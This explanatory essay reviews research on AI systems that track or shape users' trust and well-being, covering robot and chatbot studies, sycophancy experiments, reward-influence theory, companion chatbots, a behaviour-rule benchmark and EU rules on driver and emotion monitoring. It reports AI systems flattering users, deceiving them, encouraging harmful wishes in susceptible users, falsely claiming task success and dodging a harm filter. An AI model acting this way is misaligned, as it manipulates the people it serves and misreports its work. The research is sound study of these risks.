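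People who realise that the robot may be trying to influence them can still be tricked. The trick fails if they already have good reason to think that carrying plates is easy for the robot, but even a perfectly rational person ends up carrying two plates if they have no idea how hard this is for the robot.

Misleading someone can also benefit them. In a second simulation, a robot and a person push a table towards a goal. The robot first pulls the table the wrong way, which convinces the person that it does not want to put in much effort, so the person takes over. This lowered the combined total of effort and distance from the goal for both. The benefit depended on the person learning from the robot's actions as the robot expected. When the person learned differently, a robot that pushed straight towards the goal could do better.

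Losey and Sadigh also tested the idea with ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to help balance a simulated pendulum. One version of the robot always helped. The other began by tipping the pendulum over, because its designers wanted people to do more of the balancing themselves. Participants were active more of the time with the second robot, but the pendulum was upright less of the time. Both robots had the goal of keeping the pendulum upright, but when participants rated whether this was each robot's goal, the average was 5.60 out of 7 for the first and 3.45 for the second. Yet they reported understanding the two robots about equally well.

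Losey and Sadigh suggest that this approach could be useful in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much leaves the patient with too little exercise. Patients there would benefit from doing more. But some of the extra activity in the study may have come from rescuing a pendulum that the robot had tipped over. A therapist could also tell the patient that the robot will help less from now on, and the study did not test whether being open in this way would work as well.

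### Flattery and trust in chatbots

In most of these simulations, the researchers decided in advance what raises trust. Chatbot users have their own reasons for trusting, and one is that the chatbot agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the writer 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

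Three experiments then tested how this affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes where the Reddit community had judged their side to be at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. The first experiment also compared a warm tone with a machine-like one. In the second, some participants were told that a person had written the reply. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

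The table shows the estimated effect of an endorsing reply compared with a critical one, in points on seven-point scales.

| | First experiment | Second experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
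| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the first two experiments, most people would say the critical reply was the better advice, since the community had judged the participant's behaviour to be wrong. Participants nevertheless trusted the endorsing reply more, although it therefore deserved less trust. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

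The effects on trust were only about 6 to 9% in the first experiment and the live chat. But if endorsement reliably earns even slightly more trust than criticism, a chatbot rewarded for trust will learn to endorse. A reward for return visits would have the same result. Cheng and colleagues suspect that training models for immediate user satisfaction has already made them more likely to endorse.

The experiments do not show whether endorsement raised trust or criticism lowered it, because they had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. In the live chat, nobody had independently judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to refuse to apologise. The participants were all in the United States, and each took part in only one reading or conversation. The 11 models include older ones such as GPT-4o, so the 49%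 may not apply to current chatbots.

In the second experiment, participants trusted the adviser less when they thought it was an AI, but the endorsing reply changed their judgements about as much as when they thought a person had written it. A warning label could therefore bring users' trust ratings closer to what a chatbot merits without changing its influence on them.

### Whether calibration is a safe objective

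Calibration avoids the most obvious problem with maximising trust, because it gives the system no incentive to raise users' trust above what the system merits. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends "matching rather than maximizing" and describes honest ways to do it. A robot can reduce overtrust by revealing the conditions in which it may fail, and undertrust by demonstrating what it can do. Structured first sessions could show new users its limits before they use it unsupervised.

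But rewarding a system for a small gap between trust and reliability does not particularly favour these methods. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) describes a robot that uses verbal, visual, audible or physical cues to lower trust when it is too high and repair it when it is too low. Some of these cues show people how reliable the robot is, while others, such as a friendly gesture, may only change how people feel about it. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) describes a study designed to test whether a robot can build, dampen, violate and repair trust within a single interaction. A robot that could do all this dependably could also set trust at a level that doesn't match its reliability.

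In the example with the green tick, trust was 0.60 and reliability 0.70. The assistant could close that gap in at least three ways:

- It could show the user its record, so that she learns it is right 70% of the time.
- It could show a fainter tick that raises her trust to exactly 0.70 and tells her nothing.
- It could give worse advice until it is right only 60% of the time.

All three reduce the gap to zero, so an objective that measures only the gap treats them as equally good.

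A stricter objective would measure whether the user knows when to trust the advice. Suppose half of the user's questions are easy and half are hard, and the assistant is right on 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. With the faint tick, her trust is 0.70 on every question, whereas with an honest confidence display it is 0.90 on easy questions and 0.50 on hard ones. Her average trust matches the assistant's overall reliability of 70% in both cases, but only the honest display helps her decide which answers to check.

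A designer can measure this difference by comparing the user's trust in each answer with whether the answer was right. The Brier score, a common method, averages the squared difference between the user's trust and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The faint tick scores 0.21 and the honest display scores 0.15, so a system that minimises this score would choose the honest display.

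Even this objective is unsafe on its own, because it rewards predictability instead of usefulness. An assistant that is always wrong gets a perfect score of zero if its user knows it is always wrong. The designer therefore also has to reward good results for the user and measure reliability independently, so that the system cannot improve its score by overstating its reliability.

Adding a reward for results does not rule out deception either, since the robots in the table-clearing and search simulations misled people to get better results. The designer would also have to restrict how the system may influence trust, for example by letting it report its record and its confidence but not fail on purpose or give advice it expects to be wrong. These restrictions need not reduce performance much. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) describes a method for a robot and a person to calibrate their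 beliefs about each other's intentions and abilities. In the paper's experiments, the method improved both the team's performance and the person's trust.

The earlier test for warranted trust, making a system worse and checking whether trust falls, would show whether the user was responding to the tick or to the quality of the advice. The test would be harder to apply to a chatbot that gives personal advice, because its users might not notice that the advice had got worse.

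## What happens when a system tries to raise well-being

Trust is useful to people only if it leads to something good, so a designer might instead reward a system for its users' well-being. But the system would still receive only a score, such as a questionnaire answer, and that score can rise without the users' lives getting better.

Suppose that a chatbot asks a woman every month how satisfied she is with her social life. She would like to see friends four times a month but sees them once. Her answer follows an invented formula:

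score = 10 − (visits she wants − visits she makes) + effect of how the chatbot asks

She starts at 10 − (4 − 1) = 7. The chatbot could raise her score to 9 in three ways:

- It could help her arrange two more visits a month, which gives 10 − (4 − 3) = 9.
- It could praise her warmly just before asking, which adds 2 points to her answer and changes nothing else.
- It could persuade her that two visits a month are plenty, which gives 10 − (2 − 1) = 9.

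All three earn the same reward, so a system that maximises its reward will use whichever is easiest. Praise takes one message, while arranging visits depends on when her friends are free.

A designer could make praise less effective at raising a user's reported well-being by having someone other than the system ask her about it on a random day. Changing what she wants is harder to rule out because it sometimes helps people. For example, a therapist may teach a perfectionist to expect less of himself. Whether the user is better off after being persuaded to want something different also depends on which theory of well-being is right.

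### When the system can change the standard

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem mathematically. In the scooter example, the rider's trust could change, but the reward was always the number of seconds lost. In their model, the reward itself depends on the person's cognitive state θ, which includes their preferences. An action a can change both the outside world s and the person:

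P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

An obvious objective is to maximise the sum of the scores that a person gives at each moment. Carroll and colleagues use the example of Bob, who does not want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories, to show how this can go wrong. He would score the first one at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who scores every later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, two conspiracy theories bring the total back to 0 and a third brings it to +100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore show him conspiracy theories and make him a believer.

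Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, but it would not protect people from clickbait, which pleases them now and disappoints them later. A longer horizon helps with clickbait because the system can take the later disappointment into account. However, Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, a longer horizon can also make things worse. If a system can permanently change a person into someone who would give higher scores on average, it will always do so if it plans far enough ahead, because any loss from persuading the person happens only once, while the higher scores continue indefinitely.

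They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system converts Bob |
| The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person finally approves of it |
| The person's at the start | The system holds people to views they might have outgrown |
| The person's, as it would have developed without the system | The system cannot help people to develop better judgement |
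| The person's at each moment, but the system may not affect how it develops | Often the system can only do nothing |
| The person's now, with no planning ahead | The system uses clickbait |
| That of one state of mind chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| That of every state of mind the person could reach, all of which must prefer the system to no system | Often the system can only do nothing |

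A system that relies on the person's judgement at the start gains nothing by changing that judgement, but it can act against what the person later wants. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that follows his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he now scores every step at −10.

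The design described earlier scores an agent's plans as if the agent could not move the person off the riverside path, and it belongs in the row about judgement that develops without the system. It removes the reward for manipulating people but would also remove the reward for teaching them anything that changes what they value.

Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers in these tiny examples, so the examples show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The researchers remain cautiously hopeful, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

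### Training on the ratings of susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model would learn to influence users in harmful ways without being asked to. (This is not the Williams whose model combined trust with self-confidence.) They rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings. These ratings do not measure well-being, but they are free and plentiful, so companies have good reason to use them as a proxy for serving users well.

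The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, training made the model's replies more like the well-rated ones and less like the badly rated ones. The researchers wrote 28 settings of four kinds, with 128,000 opening situations.

| Conversation | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
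|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | The user's pleasure after going ahead | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The simulated users rewarded the harmful behaviour, and it appeared within a few rounds of training. Many real people would thank a therapist for an uncomfortable truth, so the researchers reran the therapy conversations with only 2% of users susceptible and the other 98% giving sensible ratings. Each user came with a short background, which for the 2% implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful wishes in those users while giving everyone else appropriate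 advice, even in versions where the background did not mention gullibility.

Such a model is hard to detect. If it misbehaves with 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of containing no misbehaviour. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity could not distinguish it from the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, but not reliably. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the trained model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned instead to cast doubt on the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

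When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Still, a designer who checked whether the system considered its users' well-being would have found that it did.

This is directly relevant to human-aware automation because the model had to infer which users were susceptible, while a system that already estimates how much each user trusts it starts with much of that information.

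The 2024 experiment used only simulated users and small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The training optimized only one or two messages ahead. In 2025, OpenAI rolled back flattering updates to a real product, which Anderson and colleagues take as a sign that the problem is not rare. The rollback does not show that real products single out susceptible users, as the models in the experiment did. That behaviour was the most worrying part of the experiment and would be the hardest to detect from outside.

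### One conversation about a personal problem

Experiments with people can show whether a chatbot that tries to help succeeds. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people, a representative UK sample, to nine groups. Everyone talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. People in eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and those in the ninth talked about hobbies. The eight groups differed in whether the chatbot had extra safety instructions, whether it aimed for practical advice, and whether it could see personal information from the participant's questionnaires. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

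By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot had not been instructed to give any. The difference of 16 percentage points is therefore a better measure than the 75.6% alone of how much more the advice conversations changed what people did, though it still relies on self-reports. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had acted on the advice, and people were about as likely to follow higher-stakes advice as lower-stakes advice.

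*Tailored to you* (2026), a later study of how personalised models affect people over time, cites evidence that users are at least somewhat critical of AI advice. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues, people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

The advice was mostly safe. The researchers screened every reply before participants saw it, and they estimate that without screening, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful message. People who received advice had temporarily lower well-being after the conversation, and at the follow-up there was no lasting difference between them and people who had talked about hobbies.

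The trial compared the advice with another kind of conversation, so it does not show that the advice was useless. Both may have helped a little, or neither. Twenty minutes is also a short time to improve someone's career. But the temporary drop matters for anyone who plans to reward a chatbot for users' well-being straight after a conversation, because the chatbot would learn to steer people away from their problems and towards their hobbies.

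The trial did find one benefit. People whose chatbot could see their personal information followed its advice slightly more often (77.7% compared with 73.6%) and reported higher well-being at the follow-up than people whose chatbot could not. That supports giving a system information about its user, although the chatbot here had questionnaire answers, not a running estimate of the user's state.

### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

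Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied repeated use in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In their main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the trial. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

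The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings and experiences, and showing interest in the user. To do this, they added a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations of Llama-3.1-70B. They multiplied the vector by five numbers from −1 to +1 to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They also randomly assigned people to personal or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

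The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones. The first seven rows use scales from 0 to 100, and the last two use standard deviations, which show how large an effect is compared with the usual differences between people.

| Measure | Effect of the warmer versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant |
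| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Positive mood just after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00, not significant |
| Social health after the month | +0.04, not significant |

The emotional health score combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being, including the WHO-5. The social health score covered loneliness and social contact. A company that rewarded its chatbot for users' mood would prefer the warmer versions, while one that used the monthly health scores would have no reason to prefer warmer or less warm versions.

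The effects also changed over time. People found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Feeling understood also declined, while sadness at the end of conversations increased. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between liking and wanting, which also occurs in addiction. They found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more showed this pattern. For warm versions combined with personal topics, it was one more in every 11.

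"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The researchers measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, and this sadness rose mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. People can be sad to lose something without depending on it. The researchers also measured behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Overall, 44% did so, but the rate did not differ significantly between the warmer and colder versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

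Discussing personal topics for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health than discussing politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 48th percentile. The personal conversations seem to have done no harm in themselves, because people who had them for a month ended up with about the same emotional health as people in another trial who had a single conversation, while people who discussed politics for a month ended up with better emotional health. The researchers did not randomly decide who joined which trial, though. They also report the political group's gain as 0.09 with an interval of 0.08 to 0.25, which is not centred on 0.09, so one of these figures is probably a misprint.

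Memory of earlier conversations made no difference to emotional or social health, although personal information was beneficial in the advice trial. Luettgau and colleagues gave their chatbot answers about the problem the person wanted to discuss, which may be more useful for giving advice than a record of earlier small talk or political debate.

### Where researchers have found benefits

Other studies are more encouraging. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the effects of long-term use. It cites De Freitas and colleagues (2026, *Journal of Consumer Research*), who found that AI companions reduce loneliness. Other work it cites found that companions can improve several aspects of long-term psychological well-being in people who already have a moderate social network. Rehearsing a difficult conversation with a chatbot can also make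 people more confident when they have the real one.

These findings are compatible with the two UK trials. Both trials recruited from the general population, where many people are not lonely and so have little loneliness to reduce. They also compared one kind of chatbot conversation with another. A lonely person who would otherwise spend the evening alone might benefit from having someone or something to talk to, even if a warm companion helps no more than a cooler one.

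Such differences are a reason for a system that maximises well-being to estimate each user's state. They also make the system's task harder, since an AI companion that helps someone with friends may encourage someone without friends to stop looking for any.

### The case for a long-term objective

Denton and colleagues at Google use the term "alignment myopia" for training AI on immediate preferences while neglecting later consequences. They argue this assumes that what users prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them. They describe how the two may diverge in thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of self. In one year-long study they cite, cancer specialists who used AI were more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. Similarly, users might give good ratings to a chatbot that drafts all their awkward messages, while forgetting how to write them themselves.

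Their evidence is stronger for some of these risks than for others. The effects on whole societies, such as weaker norms of reciprocity, are largely predictions. They say current training methods are not the only cause of the harms they describe.

Anderson and colleagues propose that providers offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. Ordinary training would remain the default for tasks such as coding and summarising. In the new mode, the provider would reward delayed outcomes, such as less regret or progress towards the user's goals. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would briefly explain any disagreement, and users could overrule it.

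The override answers part of the worry about paternalism, but it also favours users' present wishes over their earlier ones. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this problem of changing preferences with Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. She then tells it to ignore that instruction and order some. An assistant with an override orders the food. That is probably the right default, because an assistant that refused adults' instructions for their own good would be worse. But it means that the assistant drops the long-term mode just when short-term and long-term wishes conflict.

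### Learning from outcomes that arrive late

Both papers acknowledge that the desired signal is hard to obtain. A user who has two conversations a day, with ten replies in each, receives 1,800 replies in 90 days. If she then answers one question about how her life is going, the developer has one number for judging all of them, whereas thumbs-up ratings could provide one for each reply.

Averaging over many users helps, but the effects may be very small. A simple trial needs about 4,400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, the size of the gap between personal and political topics. Adjusting for how people felt at the start, as Kirk and colleagues did, would reduce that number to somewhere over 1,000. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily run one such comparison. But training involves a very large number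 of small adjustments, and the company could not wait a month to measure the effect of each.

By the time a study produces results, users may also have moved on to another model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April, so a six-month study that began when Opus 4.6 was released would have ended four months after Opus 4.7 came out.

Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of signal. The one that takes the least effort scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user to tolerate uncertainty or to see another person's point of view. The one that takes the most effort asks people later which conversations left them with less regret or greater clarity. A value model falls between the two, using part of a conversation to predict how things will turn out.

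A value model can turn one late outcome into many early rewards. Suppose it predicts a 0.50 chance of a good outcome when a conversation starts, 0.40 after the first reply and 0.65 after the second. The first reply gets a reward of −0.10 and the second gets +0.25. The rewards add up to 0.15, the difference between the last prediction and the first, so the chatbot cannot gain extra reward by lowering the prediction and then raising it again. If the real outcome is also part of the reward, prediction errors may slow learning but do not change which behaviour is best.

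For most conversations, nobody will ever know the real outcome. The value model's last prediction then has to stand in for it, so the chatbot can gain from conversations that the model rates as promising even if they don't turn out well. Williams and colleagues found something similar when they used a language model to screen out harmful conversations. Their chatbot learned subtler behaviour that the screening missed.

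Waiting longer to survey people also addresses only one of the two ways a system can raise a well-being score without improving someone's life. After three months, the effect of a compliment will have worn off, but a change in what the person wants may remain, and the system will have had those three months to cause it.

A company can optimise a recommender system for longer-term results and still use a poor measure of them. Denton and colleagues recount that platforms first maximised clicks and later turned to long-term value, which they mostly measured by engagement, such as whether users kept coming back. Denton and colleagues call for new ways to turn long-term evidence into training objectives but do not propose a particular one.

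Critics object that long-term measurement is too noisy and threatens privacy. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already train on substitutes such as engagement, whose long-term effects nobody audits. This is a good argument for measuring long-term well-being but a weaker one for maximising it, because a measure stays more informative while the system has no incentive to influence it. Anderson and colleagues partly allow for this by suggesting that developers use follow-up surveys for evaluation first, and for training only once they have validated them.

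### Forbidding behaviours instead

A developer could also give up on maximising any state of the user and simply prohibit behaviour that seems likely to do harm. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, wrote a set of such rules and tested how well chatbots follow them. They drew on earlier research and consulted psychologists and people who work on online safety. The rules that can be checked in a single reply fall under three principles:

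- Chatbots should be open about not being human. They should not imitate hesitant speech, say "we" as if they were people, fail to correct users who treat them as a person, or suggest moving to another channel unasked.
- They should protect relationships between people. They should not invent a personal life, claim emotions, defer to users who are wrong, flatter, or offer themselves as a replacement for human company.
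- They should not use tricks to prolong a conversation beyond what the user wanted.

Each rule is a default that an informed adult can change, for example by asking for role-play.

To find realistic test cases, the researchers searched WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A small language model first picked out casual conversations in which ChatGPT seemed to break a rule, and two stronger models then checked its choices. Removing duplicates left 322 opening messages. The researchers added 647 more by having language models rewrite other real messages to make a violation more likely. They found no usable cases for the rule about moving to another channel, which left nine rules and 3,147 checks. For each check, Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether a chatbot's reply broke a particular rule. Using a judge from OpenAI or Google instead barely changed the ranking.

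The benchmark came out in May 2026 with results for 22 models, and the researchers later added four from September.

| Model | Checks violated |
|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 34% |
| GPT-4o | about 40% |
| DeepSeek and Qwen models | around 60% |
| Grok-3 | 67.3% |

(The figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-4o combine separate results for the original and the rewritten messages.)

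Grok went from the highest rate to the lowest in 19 months, so developers can evidently change this behaviour quickly. Greater general ability does not guarantee a low rate, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both score higher than Grok-4.7 on a broad index of ability but have higher rates. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason did not change its rate either. Across all 26 models, the most common failures, each at 63%, were omitting any disclosure that the chatbot is an AI and offering it as a replacement for human relationships.

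Because the opening messages were public from May, developers could have trained their September models on them. The researchers therefore withheld 229 longer conversations in which ChatGPT broke a rule only after its first reply. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again had the lowest rates, at 20.1% and 24.0%, so their good results do not depend on having seen the public messages. Some other models did much worse in longer conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth place to 14th, mainly because it flattered users and imitated human speech more often.

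The researchers kept only messages that had led at least one older chatbot to break a rule, so the benchmark is harder than typical conversations. Its percentages therefore do not show how often chatbots break these rules in ordinary use.

Rules are much more practical than a long-term objective because a developer can check a reply against them within seconds, without waiting three months to learn how the user's life has gone. Rules also give the chatbot no incentive to change what the user wants. But the chatbot may still need to track the user's state, because some rules apply only in certain circumstances. To follow the rule about replacing human company, for example, it has to notice that the user is distressed or having trouble with a relationship.

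Rules also leave a lot out. A chatbot that answered every personal question with "I am an AI and cannot help" would probably pass nearly every check without helping anyone. And when developers train a model to avoid one harmful behaviour, it may learn another that no rule covers. The booking assistant, for example, stopped lying but began talking people out of their trips.

Huang and colleagues describe a violation as behaviour that earlier research links to risk, not as proof of harm. The four-week trial supports part of that link. Its warmer chatbots claimed to have feelings and experiences, which the rules forbid, and people became more attached to them. The trial found no difference in emotional or social health between users of the warmer and colder versions, so the case for these rules rests more on attachment and honesty than on measured loss of well-being.

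The trial also gives some idea of how the rules might affect a chatbot's appeal. Participants found the colder versions much less engaging on the first day, but grew to like them more over the weeks, and most of the gap had closed by the twentieth session. A company that tested a rule-following chatbot for only one day would overestimate how much its users would miss the warmth.

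## Who may track a user's state and act on it

A chatbot that detects a user's loneliness or distress may have to choose between what the user asks for and what seems good for them. Suppose a man has talked to a companion chatbot for five hours a night since his divorce. The chatbot estimates that he depends on it, but he has told it never to mention the subject. If it suggests that he call a friend, it acts on its estimate against his stated wish.

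Philosophers call this kind of interference paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) defines it as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes that this will benefit them. A suggestion barely limits the man's liberty, but less visible methods can interfere with him more. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a definition that also covers interference with a person's decision-making. A chatbot that quietly gave the man duller answers so that he would log off earlier would fit that definition, even though it refused him nothing.

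The argument that a system may act against a user's stated wish has three premises:

1. The system's estimate of the user's state is reliable.
2. The harm that it would prevent is serious.
3. The user has agreed to the intervention, or would agree if he were well informed and thinking clearly.

Under the encyclopedia's definition, the intervention isn't paternalistic if the user has agreed to it. If he hasn't but would, it is still paternalistic but may be justified. In the encyclopedia's example, people know they can become depressed, so they might all accept a short intervention to find out whether a suicidal person is depressed and to try to treat the depression.

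How reliable an estimate of a user's state must be depends on what the system does with it. If a car beeps by mistake, the driver is briefly irritated, but a mistaken message to a user's mother may reveal something he wanted to keep from her.

### How often an alert is right

Suppose that a detector catches 90% of users who are in a suicidal crisis and wrongly flags 1% of those who are not, and that 0.1% of users are in such a crisis. These numbers are invented. Among a million users, the results would be:

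| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

P(in crisis, given an alert) = 900 / 10,890 ≈ 0.08

About 11 out of 12 alerts would therefore concern someone who is not in crisis. Catching every case would raise the share of correct alerts only to 9%, but cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. The share also depends on how common crises are. If 5% of users were in crisis, 83% of the original detector's alerts would be correct.

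The earlier rule for when to adapt to a user implies that acting on an alert with an 8% chance of being right helps on average only if a correct intervention does more than 11 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. Showing a helpline number probably meets that standard, but sending police to someone's home may not.

A second check can increase the share of alerts that are correct. Suppose that human reviewers read every flagged conversation, confirm 90% of the true cases and wrongly confirm 5% of the others. They would confirm 810 true cases and about 500 false ones, so 62% of the confirmed alerts would be correct. But the detector and the reviewers would miss 190 of the 1,000 people in crisis, and the reviewers would have read the private conversations of almost 10,000 people who were not in crisis.

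### A drowsy driver

The argument is strongest for a driver who is falling asleep. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires new vehicles to assess how alert their drivers are and warn them if necessary. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets the technical rules for vehicles that can go faster than 70 km/h. The system looks for signs of drowsiness in the driving itself, such as fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones. It has to work without facial recognition or other biometric information. It must warn drivers who reach level 8 ("Sleepy, some effort to keep awake") on a nine-point sleepiness scale.

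The Commission refers to the "relative immaturity of existing technologies" and says that the requirements for these systems should be realistic. Manufacturers must test a system on at least ten people, each of whom must have at least one episode that should trigger a warning. Ten episodes would give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If a system caught seven of them, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

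A rough estimate of a driver's fatigue is acceptable because a warning does little harm and a crash can be fatal. The Commission says that fatigue is a factor in 10 to 25% of road crashes in the EU. Those crashes also injure people other than the driver, so paternalism is not the only reason for a warning. Dworkin's essay *Paternalism*, which is separate from the encyclopedia entry, starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that society may interfere with people's liberty only to protect itself. Even that principle would allow a warning to a driver who might hit someone.

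The law does not require the driver's consent to the monitoring, and the driver cannot switch it off. Manufacturers may let drivers silence the warnings, but these normally return the next time the car is started.

Since 7 July 2026, every new car and van in the EU has also needed a system that warns distracted drivers, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The French government information site Service-Public describes a camera behind the steering wheel that monitors the driver's attention. The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* reports that privacy advocates are wary of the camera, although safety researchers welcome it.

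The 2019 regulation partly answers the privacy objection. Drowsiness and distraction systems must delete their data immediately after processing and may never share it with third parties. An insurer therefore cannot buy a record of how often a driver nods off, and a haulage company cannot use these systems to compare its drivers. But this protection covers only the systems the regulation requires, so it would not apply to an extra camera the company installed itself.

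### A stressed worker

Suppose the haulage company's own camera estimates drivers' stress from their faces and voices, and managers can see the results. The company says it wants to prevent burnout.

The first premise is doubtful, because faces and bodily signals are weak evidence of what any one person feels. The second may hold, because burnout is serious. The third is also doubtful, because a driver who needs her job cannot easily refuse, so her signature on a consent form proves little. She might welcome a reading that only she could see, but she would have good reason to object if it could affect her shifts or promotion.

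Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble mentions the limited reliability of such systems and the imbalance of power at work and in education. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

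The medical and safety exceptions are narrower than they sound. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, they do not cover general monitoring of stress at work or systems intended to detect burnout, so the haulage company's stated purpose would not qualify.

The ban does not cover fatigue because the Act treats it as a physical state, like pain, rather than an emotion. The company may therefore use its camera to warn a driver that he is falling asleep, but not to tell his manager that he is stressed. The guidelines also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm, so it does not cover software that guesses workers' moods from the wording of their emails, although an employer could learn just as much that way. Data protection law still applies to both fatigue detection and email analysis.

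It is less clear how the ban applies to an estimate of trust. The preamble's examples of emotions include anger, shame and satisfaction, but not trust. Lee and See describe trust as an attitude that is partly a feeling, so if a factory inferred its operators' trust from their skin conductance, a regulator could reasonably decide either that the ban applies or that it doesn't.

### A chatbot user who seems dependent

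None of the three premises clearly holds for the divorced man. Five hours a night may be a sign of dependence, but a housebound person could spend as long with a chatbot and be better off for it. The harm is also uncertain, since the four-week trial of warmer chatbots found greater attachment but no average decline in emotional or social health. And the man has said he doesn't want the chatbot to raise the subject.

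The encyclopedia retells an example from Mill in which a man is about to walk across a damaged bridge, and nobody nearby speaks his language well enough to warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would then let him cross if he chose to. Similarly, the chatbot could still tell the divorced man once how much time he spends with it and ask whether that is what he wants.

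Some paternalists would go further. A weak paternalist would interfere if the man's habits were defeating his own goals, for instance if he had said he wanted to see more of his friends. A strong paternalist would also interfere if the man preferred the chatbot to his friends, because they would consider that preference a mistake.

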